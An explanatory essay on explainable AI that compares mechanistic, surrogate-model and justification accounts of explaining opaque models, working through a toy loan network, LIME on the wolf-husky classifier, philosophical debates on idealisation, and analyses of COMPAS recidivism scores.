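# What must an explanation of an opaque AI system describe? Mechanism, simpler model or justification

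## What it could mean to explain an opaque model

An opaque model, or black box, is an AI model whose outputs people cannot explain, even when they can inspect its code and internal numbers. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of computer science that tries to explain these outputs. Philosophers of science, who have long debated what explanation is, also work on the problem. Members of both groups disagree among themselves about what an explanation of an opaque model must describe. Some want it to describe the process inside the model that produced the output. Others would accept a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way. Still others want the reasons that justify the output, or that justify a decision based on it.

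A bank's neural network refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £28,000 a year, has some debt, and lives in a district where many earlier borrowers paid late. She asks why. An engineer who has traced the computation tells her that her district's payment record switched on one unit inside the network, which pushed the output to "refuse". An analyst who has only seen which applicants succeed tells her that the network turns down people earning under £30,000, a rule that predicts its decisions 95% of the time. The branch manager tells her that on her income the repayments would have left her too little to live on, so lending to her would have been wrong.

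All three accounts may be true at once, but they need not be. Suppose the network ignores income, and low earners tend to live in districts with bad records. The analyst's rule still correctly predicts 95 decisions in 100, though the applicant's income had nothing to do with her refusal. The network also refuses her neighbour, who earns £60,000. The engineer's account is correct for him too, but the rule wrongly predicts that he will get the loan. The manager's reason could be sound even though nothing in the network corresponds to it. If the applicant has savings that would easily cover the repayments, the manager is wrong, but the engineer and the analyst are still right.

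### From weights to an output

A neural network consists of units in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies any signal passing along it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes each unit as adding up its weighted inputs and sending a signal onward if the sum is above a threshold.

An invented network for assessing the loan application illustrates the arithmetic. It has three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: income (0.28 for this applicant), debt (0.4) and the district's record of late payment (0.8). Two hidden units, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output.

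- Unit A computes 0 × income + 2 × debt + 1 × district = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Its threshold is 2, so it stays silent and passes on 0.
- Unit B computes 0 × income + 0.5 × debt + 2 × district = 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8. Its threshold is 1.5, so it passes on 1.
- The output unit adds A and B and gets 1. Its threshold is 0.5, so the answer is "refuse".

Anyone can check the engineer's story here by intervention, which means changing one variable while holding the others fixed. If debt is set to zero, B still receives 1.6 and the bank still refuses the loan. Changing income to any value has no effect. Lowering the district's figure to 0.65 reduces B's sum to 1.5, which is no longer above the threshold, so the bank lends.

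Fleisher highlights two ways real networks differ from this one. They are enormous, some with hundreds of billions of connections, and a training procedure, not a programmer, set their weights by adjusting them whenever the network made a mistake on its examples.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that teachers explain those lines to students every year. Researchers can also read all of the trained network's millions of weights and recompute every step, so in a sense they have a complete description of it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog, other than by pointing to the weights.

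Lillicrap and Kording trace the gap to compression. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. They expect human-like performance to be hard to compress as well, because the world is full of particulars that no short formula contains (balloons are rubber or foil, and children or clowns often hold them). They report that networks for ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand even the shrunken versions.

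How far to take this pessimism is debatable. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that it is reasonable to expect a satisfying description of a network that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activity values, though it does not guarantee one for every network. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed that a useful "intermediate language" might eventually be found. Neither paper treats a list of weights as understanding.

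The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and Fleisher follows her. The first is secrecy, as when a company treats its code as a trade secret. The second is lack of technical training, which would keep most applicants from understanding the model even if the bank published everything. The third is complexity. Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching may make up for missing training, but neither helps developers who already have the code and the weights and still cannot say why the model does what it does. Fleisher adds that even knowing which feature of the world each unit tracks might not help, because those features could be too abstract or too oddly drawn to make sense to a person.

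### What needs explaining, and what explains it

Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In an example from Räz (2024), *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the explanandum is that a window shattered, and the explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, treat both as sets of statements, one about the event and the other accounting for it. People disagree about the target of explanation for opaque models, that is, whether an explanation has to describe the mechanism, the input-output behaviour or the justifying reasons.

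A model's input-output behaviour is which output it gives for each input, regardless of how it computes that output. Räz distinguishes this behaviour from the model that computes it, and also shows that a refused applicant might have many different questions in mind. "Why did I get this result?" covers, in principle, the whole history that led to the result. "Why a refusal and not an approval?" is narrower, and "Which applications close to mine would have succeeded?" is narrower still. The answer to this last question is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to differ. In the invented network, the answer is a district record of 0.65 or lower. No change to the applicant's debt alone would have helped. Räz warns against concluding that the inside of the model is irrelevant to her. Even if she only wants to understand the output,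 a good explanation of it may still have to draw on the weights or on how the bank trained the model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. In the loan network, the entities are the units and connections, the activities are the summing and switching, and the organisation is the wiring that puts B between the district's record and the verdict. In a large network, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the components that they claim carries out one task.

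A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to the outputs of an opaque one to explain it. Mattioli and colleagues recount that XAI did not always need surrogates. MYCIN, an early program that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, worked from explicit rules and could display its reasoning to a physician. Most machine-learning models have no such rules, so explaining them often came to mean finding a more readable approximation. Such an explanation is post hoc, meaning that it explains a finished model without changing it.

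The analyst's income rule is a very small surrogate. Its fidelity is the degree to which its outputs match those of the network. If *f* is the network, *g* the rule, and the analyst tries both on *n* applications, then

fidelity = (number of applications *x* for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*,

which here is 95/100, or 0.95. Faithfulness is something else. An account is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and as an account of that the income rule fails completely, since the network gives income a weight of zero. Not every writer keeps the two words apart. Fleisher calls a surrogate "perfectly locally faithful" when it classifies every sample near a given case as the original does, and that is fidelity over a small region.

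According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), most of XAI consists of approximations of this sort, which resemble scientific models more than they resemble explanations as philosophers or ordinary people understand the word. Newtonian physics, for example, breaks down at very large and very small scales, but it is good enough for much everyday engineering, and an engineer who knows its limits can rely on it within them. A surrogate has limits too, because whoever builds it must trade simplicity against accuracy and against the range of cases it covers.

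Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an insect with six legs and four wings for a bee. If she is told that it has three wings, she will still think it is a bee, since it has probably lost one. If she is told that it has two, she may well decide it is a fly. No single number for "the importance of wings" captures that difference. A specialist can work around this limitation, but a loan applicant who receives only the number cannot. They conclude that most available methods give explanations that are at best reliable locally and misleading globally. This is a stronger objection to how people give out surrogates than to surrogates themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that an approximation can explain if its limits are documented and the recipient understands them.

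The branch manager, unlike the engineer and the analyst, gave a justification. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, usually one about causes. A justification, in his usage, explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone arrived at it. The difference is easy to miss because both can answer a question that begins with "why". In an example Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the answer to why planets are spherical comes from physics, while the answer to why ball bearings are spherical is what their designers wanted the shape for.

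Justification has two senses. Epistemic justification means the reasons for believing that an output is correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a definition on which it answers the question of why we should believe the prediction. Normative justification means the reasons that make a decision about someone right or permissible. The bank might have excellent evidence that people from this district default, which would justify its prediction, but still wrong the applicant by refusing her a loan because of her neighbours' habits. Conversely, it might rightly turn down someone who lied on the form, even if its prediction of default was poor.

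### Three positions, and an ambiguity in one of them

Williams and colleagues report a common reason in their field for wanting the mechanism. Many different algorithms can carry out the same task, so a model's behaviour does not reveal which one it uses. Knowing the parts also shows where to intervene. A bank that wanted to stop penalising districts would have to change the connections into A and B, and the income rule does not show those connections.

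Philosophers debated whether an explanation must describe a mechanism before XAI researchers did. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) contrasts the mechanist view that a model must reveal causal structure with accounts in which a mathematical or computational model can explain a phenomenon without any commitment about the underlying mechanism. Miller argues that showing someone a causal chain is not enough to explain anything to her, because people want one or two causes that bear on their question, and a lay user cannot be expected to pick them out.

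The case for a simpler model rests on scientists' use of idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods in a model that help people understand the thing modelled. Fleisher's example is a student of Newtonian mechanics, who gains some real understanding of why objects fall although the theory is strictly false. Critics reply that a surrogate computes something different from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, so it offers a rationalisation. Fleisher argues that understanding requires information about causal patterns, but not perfect fidelity or a shared algorithm. By that standard, the income rule is a bad surrogate. A method that altered the inputs and queried the network again, as the popular technique LIME does, would have been more likely to find the district's record. It is unclear how often real surrogates preserve the dependencies that matter.

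People who ask for justification are concerned with the person the decision affects. Someone who has lost a loan, a job or her freedom needs to know whether the decision was right so that she can contest it if it was not, and a description of the mechanism will not tell her that. Some read a right to an explanation into European data protection law on grounds like these. Fleisher thinks the justifying reason must be the one that drove the decision. If the bank cites low income but the decision rested on something else, he argues, it has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly worry that an explainer will name an acceptable feature that is really a proxy for a legally protected one. If they are right, a justification must draw partly on the mechanism, or at least on a faithful account of what the output depended on. Someone who thinks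 a refusal can be fair whatever produced it will not accept that requirement.

Pluralists hold that what an explanation must describe depends on who is asking, while others think a model with proven reliability may need no explanation.

The phrase "simpler model" covers two different proposals. The bank could keep its network and use the income rule to explain it to applicants, or it could scrap the network and decide by the rule. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) has separate entries for the two kinds of model. The first is a surrogate or proxy model, and the second is a "glass-box" model, whose decision-making developers and domain experts can understand directly. An interpretable model in this second sense is used in place of an opaque one.

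Once the rule replaces the network, it is the mechanism that makes the decisions, so the neighbour on £60,000 gets his loan. Fidelity no longer matters because there is no network left for the rule to match. The bank must now ask whether the rule predicts defaults as well as the network did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many uses interpretable models are about as accurate as opaque ones, but Fleisher reports that many developers see a real loss of accuracy in tasks such as visual recognition and translation.

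## The wolf and husky classifier, explained by a simpler model

To show what a surrogate model can do, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad image classifier and tested whether people would notice its flaw. They picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, on these photographs. The features came from an early layer of Inception, Google's pre-trained image-recognition network, so none of them had a label such as "snow" or "ears". On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

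Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately linked wolves with snow in the training data. This makes the experiment more useful, because they knew in advance what a correct explanation would have to mention. Fleisher mistakenly describes the link as a coincidence.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called one wolf without snow a husky and one husky in snow a wolf. The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. Next, they saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts of each picture had counted most towards the answer, and they answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the replies and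 decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the sample is small. They also don't describe a comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not for all 13 extra students who named snow.

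A similar problem turned up in a text classifier that nobody had sabotaged. It sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it correctly sorted 94% of the messages it had not seen in training. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, and its accuracy on web pages about the same two subjects was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first version, which did worse on the web pages. Most of the online workers who compared explanations of the two picked the better second version, although they had no expertise in machine learning.

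### How LIME builds an explanation

The explanations came from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which the same paper introduced. "Model-agnostic" means LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, not its weights, so it works the same way on any classifier. LIME takes four steps to explain the classifier's output for a photograph of a husky in snow.

1. Software divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
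2. The classifier gives its probability of "wolf" for every copy.
3. Each copy gets a weight according to how near it is to the original, so a copy with one grey patch counts for more than a copy with twenty.
4. LIME fits a linear formula to the weighted answers. The formula has one number for each patch, and the patches with the largest numbers make up the explanation.

If *f* is the classifier, the last step looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

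L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

L is the loss, which measures how badly *g* matches *f* near the original photograph. To calculate it, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs on each copy, multiplies the square by the copy's weight π, and adds up the results. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of patches with a non-zero weight in the formula. Because of this penalty, LIME can choose a shorter formula over a longer one that matches the classifier more closely.

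A made-up photograph with only two patches, the snow (*s*) and the muzzle (*m*), is small enough to work through by hand. Each variable is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the four possible copies of the photograph have equal weight. The table gives the probability of "wolf" from two invented classifiers for each copy, and the linear formula that best fits each classifier.

| Snow | Muzzle | Snow classifier | 0.2 + 0.6*s* + 0.1*m* | Joint classifier | 0.025 + 0.35*s* + 0.35*m* |
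|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

The formula for the snow classifier is exact. Hiding the snow always lowers the probability by 0.6, and hiding the muzzle always lowers it by 0.1. But suppose LIME adds a penalty of 0.02 to the loss for each non-zero weight. The exact formula has no loss and two weights, so its total is 0.04. The shorter formula 0.25 + 0.6*s* leaves out the muzzle and is off by 0.05 in all four cases. Its loss is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, and with one weight its total is 0.03. LIME would choose the shorter formula, so the explanation would show only the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues used a cruder penalty, a fixed limit on the number of patches or words in an explanation.

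The joint classifier gives a high probability only when the snow and the muzzle are both visible. Its best linear formula instead adds 0.35 for each of them separately, and is off by 0.175 on every copy. Hiding the snow lowers the classifier's probability by 0.7 if the muzzle is visible and has no effect if the muzzle is grey. The weight of 0.35 is the average of those two effects, and no actual change to the picture changes the probability by that amount.

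An either-or classifier gives 0.9 if at least one patch is visible and 0.2 if both are grey. Its best formula is 0.375 + 0.35*s* + 0.35*m*, which has the same weights as the formula for the joint classifier. A LIME explanation shows these weights, as a bar chart or as a picture with the important patches highlighted. Yet if 0.5 separates "husky" from "wolf", hiding the snow alone changes the joint classifier's answer but not the either-or classifier's.

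Equal weighting slightly misrepresents LIME, which is supposed to favour copies close to the original. If the copy with two grey patches had almost no influence on the fit, the weights for the joint classifier would approach 0.7 each, which is exactly the effect of hiding either patch. The weights for the either-or classifier would approach zero. The two classifiers would then get different explanations, but the explanation of the either-or classifier would be that neither patch matters, although hiding both turns "wolf" into "husky". The explanation therefore depends on σ, which somebody has to choose.

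Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a classifier might be so far from linear, even close to the case in question, that no linear explanation would be faithful. They suggested showing users an estimate of how well the explanation matches the classifier. That estimate would have to compare probabilities, because a check on verdicts alone would miss the problem with the joint classifier. Its linear formula falls on the correct side of 0.5 for all four copies.

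They also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words from any product review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features, but weaker evidence that it shows how they work together, since an explanation of the joint classifier would include both patches and pass the same test.

The problem is more with linear formulas than with surrogates in general. LIME's definition also allows small decision trees, and a tree that checks for visible snow and then for a visible muzzle reproduces the joint classifier exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues left trees for later work. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation in the same way, as a low-complexity model that closely matches an opaque one over some region of its inputs,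 but it fits logical rules to neural networks trained on people's preferences among recipes.

### Rationalisation or idealisation

The students learned something true about the classifier from formulas that work nothing like it. Some critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen, writing about health care in 2021, called the apparent advantage of post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argued that such explanations give people a false impression of understanding the model better, which they named "ersatz understanding". This is the rationalisation objection, which Fleisher sets out in three premises.

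1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
2. It does not match the opaque model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these shortcomings probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding. This conclusion is milder than the critics' own claims. Rudin, for instance, argues that such explanations must be wrong. Fleisher prefers the milder version because it is easier to defend and would still be enough to show that methods like LIME fail to serve their purpose.

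He grants the first two premises. If a simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, we would not need to keep the opaque one. He rejects the third premise because Newtonian mechanics and many other scientific models have the same two shortcomings and still provide understanding. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It falsely treats the molecules as if they did not interact, and its predictions are inaccurate under some conditions. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the interactions and is accurate over a wider range, but the simpler law still captures a real regularity in how gases behave.

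Some false models are simply wrong, unlike the ideal gas law, so Fleisher looks for signs that LIME's falsehoods are useful idealisations. One sign is that they make the model simple enough to follow, although he concedes that this is weak evidence by itself, since anybody can make up a simple model that is false. Another is what philosophers call flagging. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interaction to zero, which is so obviously untrue that a competent reader takes it to mean that interaction makes too little difference to matter. Fleisher reads the grey areas in a LIME picture the same way. The short formula for the snow classifier fits this description well, because it gives the muzzle a weight of zero when the true figure is 0.1, which is too small to change the verdict on its own.

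The remaining sign is that an idealisation can isolate one causal pattern among many. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for others that have not. To explain how such sharing could evolve, biologists model it as a long series of exchanges between two bats, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect real bats, but the biologists leave them out to make the benefits of returning a favour easier to see. Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar when it concentrates on inputs close to the original. A large enough change to some other feature might also alter the decision, but it is more useful for a loan applicant to know the effect of a small rise in her income than the effect of an enormous change in her existing loans.

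If LIME is flagging, a grey patch makes no difference, but if it is isolating a pattern, the patch may make a great deal of difference and LIME has left it out. The person looking at the picture cannot tell which is the case. This matters less with a physical law, because the people who use it have usually learned what it leaves out. The two grey patches that LIME might show for the either-or classifier would mislead almost anyone.

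Fleisher also considers how anyone could know that a surrogate is right about a model nobody understands. He answers that scientists are in the same position with bats and the climate, which they know only through models. They judge a model by how well it fits the evidence and predicts new results, and he would judge surrogates the same way. He admits that many current surrogates might not do well. LIME and SHAP, another popular method that scores features, can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and people can manipulate some methods into giving wrong explanations.

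*LIMEtree* (2020) points out that two runs of LIME on the same photograph may produce different explanations, because the altered copies are random. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random process, makes every run produce the same explanation, but this only makes LIME look stable. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weighting by nearness to make LIME fairly robust to this kind of noise.

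Fleisher accepts that successful uses of these methods may be rare now. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from giving real understanding, and the husky experiment supports that claim. Snow drove the classifier's answers, and although the surrogates computed something quite different from the classifier, they helped nearly all the students notice the snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues could check the explanation against a flaw they had planted, which someone using LIME on an unfamiliar model cannot do.

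### Surrogates as toy models

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, agrees that a surrogate can give understanding without being true, but he has different surrogates in mind and explains differently why they work. In science, a toy model is a very simple, highly idealised model of something complex. Páez thinks that short lists of rules and small decision trees can serve as toy models of an opaque model, provided they approximate it over all its inputs and not just around a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues' own summary of their classifier comes close to what he wants. According to the summary, the classifier labels a picture "wolf" if there is snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. A person can use that rule to work out how the classifier would label a wolf on a lawn.

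Páez thinks that being able to work out such things is a large part of understanding. He had already argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people can understand something partly on the basis of false information. His paper on toy models adds that someone who understands an opaque model can use it, manipulate it and reason correctly about what it would do with different inputs. An advantage of this account is that other people can test for these abilities. He therefore requires that a toy surrogate approximate the opaque model reasonably well, and that studies show the people it is meant for can interpret it.

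One of his examples comes from Bastani and colleagues, who extracted a decision tree from a random forest, an opaque model that combines many trees. The forest classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The extracted tree was less accurate than the forest, but people who used it answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules. A patient could also use the tree to see that lowering her cholesterol and smoking less might change her classification.

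Páez denies that toy surrogates are idealisations in Fleisher's sense. The gas law keeps the factors that make a difference and leaves out the rest, and for any given question there should be one correct answer about which factors matter. But many decision trees can match the same opaque model equally well while using different features, and he thinks there is no known ground truth for choosing between them. Surrogates also differ from the simplifications that scientists remove once they have faster computers, because restoring all the missing detail to a surrogate would reproduce the opaque model. Páez concludes that a surrogate's value comes from what it enables particular people to do, which will differ between a developer who wants to find errors and a patient who wants to reduce her risk.

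Páez's account may depend on truth more than he acknowledges. Suppose that two decision trees match the wolf classifier equally well on a set of photographs, but one uses snow and the other uses pine trees, which appear in the same pictures. The two give different predictions for a husky under a pine tree in summer. At most one matches what the classifier would predict, and anyone can find out which by running the classifier on such a photograph. Someone who relied on the wrong tree would reason badly about new cases, and by Páez's own standard she would not understand the classifier. A useful surrogate therefore has to get at least some of the dependencies right, which is close to what Fleisher means by a causal pattern.

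Páez is much less impressed by local methods such as LIME. He argues that altering one input at a time yields piecemeal correlations that users cannot generalise in any obvious way, so they need a view of the whole model before the explanation of a single case makes sense. The husky experiment does not really contradict him, since the students saw explanations of ten photographs and could compare them. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised the same need and supplemented LIME with a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases to give people an idea of how the model behaves overall.

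### Which distortions are acceptable

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM had a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shortcut saved computing time but overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the model with the ideal gas law. Both contain deliberate falsehoods, so falsehood cannot explain why the gas law is acceptable and the nitrogen model is not. The same applies to surrogate models. She thinks critics are wrong to reject LIME merely because it is inaccurate, but she also complains that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at a respectable kind of idealisation, without asking whether it succeeds.

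Her framework, whose name stands for separating idealisation from deceptive explanations, examines a method in stages. Researchers first say what the explanation is for, then what kind of idealisation it uses and why that kind suits the purpose. Next they set out the standards such an idealisation must meet and turn them into testable rules. Finally they check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. An idealisation can fail at any stage, or because one stage does not fit another.

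Sullivan's working hypothesis is that LIME and SHAP are attempts at minimalist idealisation, an idea she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A minimalist idealisation may leave out or distort only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can show that the ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature. They can derive a more accurate equation by adding successive terms for the interactions between molecules, and under those conditions the extra terms contribute almost nothing.

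The same check works on the two-patch classifiers if we add a term, *sm*, for the snow and muzzle together. For the snow classifier, the coefficient of *sm* is zero, so the linear formula has left out nothing. For the joint classifier, the corrected formula is 0.2 + 0.7*sm*, with no separate weights for the snow and the muzzle. The linear formula fails as a minimalist idealisation of the joint classifier because it distorts what makes the difference to the output, which is whether both patches are present.

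Nobody can write out the full formula for a real image classifier, so Sullivan looks for rules that researchers could test without it.

- *Map* requires the surrogate to give the same output as the opaque model for every input.
- *Elimination* requires the opaque model's decision to stay the same when someone removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- *Prob* relaxes either of the other rules, so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold.

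If the penalty allows only one patch in the explanation, elimination distinguishes the two classifiers. The explanation of the snow classifier keeps the snow and drops the muzzle. Hiding the muzzle leaves the probability at 0.8, so the answer is still "wolf". For the joint classifier, LIME has to drop one of two equally good patches. Hiding either one lowers the probability to 0.2, and the answer becomes "husky".

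If the explanation of the joint classifier keeps both patches, it treats nothing as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove and it passes the elimination rule automatically. It also passes the map rule if the comparison is between verdicts. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may need to satisfy both rules to count as a minimalist idealisation. The joint classifier shows that even satisfying both would not be enough when the tests compare only verdicts, because neither test checks how the features combine.

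Sullivan finds that the leading methods fall short in practice. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse, so none of them satisfied map. She doubts that even 80% agreement would support a strong claim about causes. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but she thinks two other findings suggest that the methods don't satisfy it. Slack and colleagues produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature, and a method that can leave out that feature does not reliably limit its distortions to what makes no difference. Ghorbani and colleagues found that very small changes to an input could greatly alter its explanation.

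Slack and colleagues set out to defeat the methods, so their success shows that a dishonest developer could hide a bias, but not how often LIME goes wrong on ordinary models. Sullivan's analysis is qualitative and reports no new measurements. It also depends on her working hypothesis, and she accepts that a method could fail as a minimalist idealisation and still succeed as another kind of idealisation.

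Elimination would be harder to test on photographs than on text, because a researcher can delete a word but has to replace a patch of a picture with something. *LIMEtree*, which also uses a photograph of a husky, warns that if the altered patch looks almost the same as the original, the change may have little effect on the classifier's output, and the explanation will be less sound. The wolf classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as to snow. If a researcher covered the snow with pale grey, the classifier might therefore still answer "wolf", and she could wrongly conclude that the snow was irrelevant.

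How much these failures matter depends on what the explanation is for. Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model. Sullivan finds this purpose unclear, because a patient may trust her doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people will trust a decision only if they know the reasons. Other researchers have shown that misleading explanations can manipulate users' trust. In the husky experiment, the explanations reduced trust in an untrustworthy classifier, and a developer looking for such faults could tolerate some errors in the explanations. If LIME pointed to the snow in most of the pictures, she could test the classifier on photographs of huskies in snow. Sullivan agrees that a probable reason may be good enough for finding errors and biases. But someone refused a loan usually wants the actual reason.

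The picture that LIME shows people can also be ambiguous. A highlighted patch of snow does not show whether the classifier was responding to snow, brightness or the lower edge of the picture. The students supplied the word "snow" themselves, and the evaluators also accepted "background". The picture was precise enough to make the students distrust the classifier, but not for them to predict how it would classify a husky on a white beach.

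Sullivan's main suggestion for repairing these failures is to combine several explanation methods, such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, instead of relying on one surrogate. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Combining methods would also make deception harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the explanations conflicted, and several at once might confuse a lay user, so she thinks the approach may suit engineers better than the public.

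A second method helps only if it does not share the weakness of the first. SHAP calculates how much a patch adds to the probability, averaged over the orders in which the patches could be added. For the joint classifier, the snow adds 0.7 if it comes after the muzzle and nothing if it comes before, so SHAP also gives it 0.35, and gives the muzzle the same. For the either-or classifier, the snow adds 0.7 only if it comes before the muzzle, and the averages are again 0.35. The two methods would agree, but neither would distinguish the classifiers. Greying out only the snow and rerunning each classifier once would distinguish them.

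## Recidivism scores, and replacing the opaque model with a simple one

American courts often consult a computed score of a person's risk of recidivism, or offending again, when they decide on bail or parole. One widely used tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), it collects 137 variables through a questionnaire. Some concern age and criminal record, and others concern money, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A secret formula turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

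Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from its documentation that people could follow the formula if Northpointe published it. COMPAS is therefore not opaque in the way a neural network is, but Rudin still counts it as a black box because outsiders must work out what it depends on from its scores alone. Anyone who fits a surrogate to a neural network's outputs is in much the same position.

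### Whether the scores depend on race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. It described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years. Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (45%) had such a score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

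Differences in age or criminal record might account for such a gap, so ProPublica also ran a logistic regression. It used race, sex, age, prior offences, the type of charge, and whether the person reoffended to predict whether a defendant had a medium or high score. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences and a felony charge, who did not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same details, it gives a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. In its main story, ProPublica reported the 45% figure and wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race". Northpointe disputed the analysis.

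Rudin sees this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS. It predicts the scores fairly well, but race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so the formula could be using race as a stand-in for something else.

To check, Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the real formula. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. People with no earlier record should therefore have the lowest possible scores for their age, and the bottom edge of a graph of scores against age should show what age alone contributes. The researchers found that this edge bends, although the documentation implies that it is straight. The raw score, from which COMPAS derives the final one, fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. They subtracted age's contribution and used several machine-learning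 methods to predict what was left. The best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race among its inputs and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are taken into account.

Rudin and colleagues wrongly criticize ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age. The published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, but this has a similar weakness because it treats everyone in a band alike. By their estimate, a 25-year-old's raw score is about 0.8 higher than that of an otherwise identical 45-year-old, yet both are in the middle band. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so some of the effect that the regression attributed to race could be due to age.

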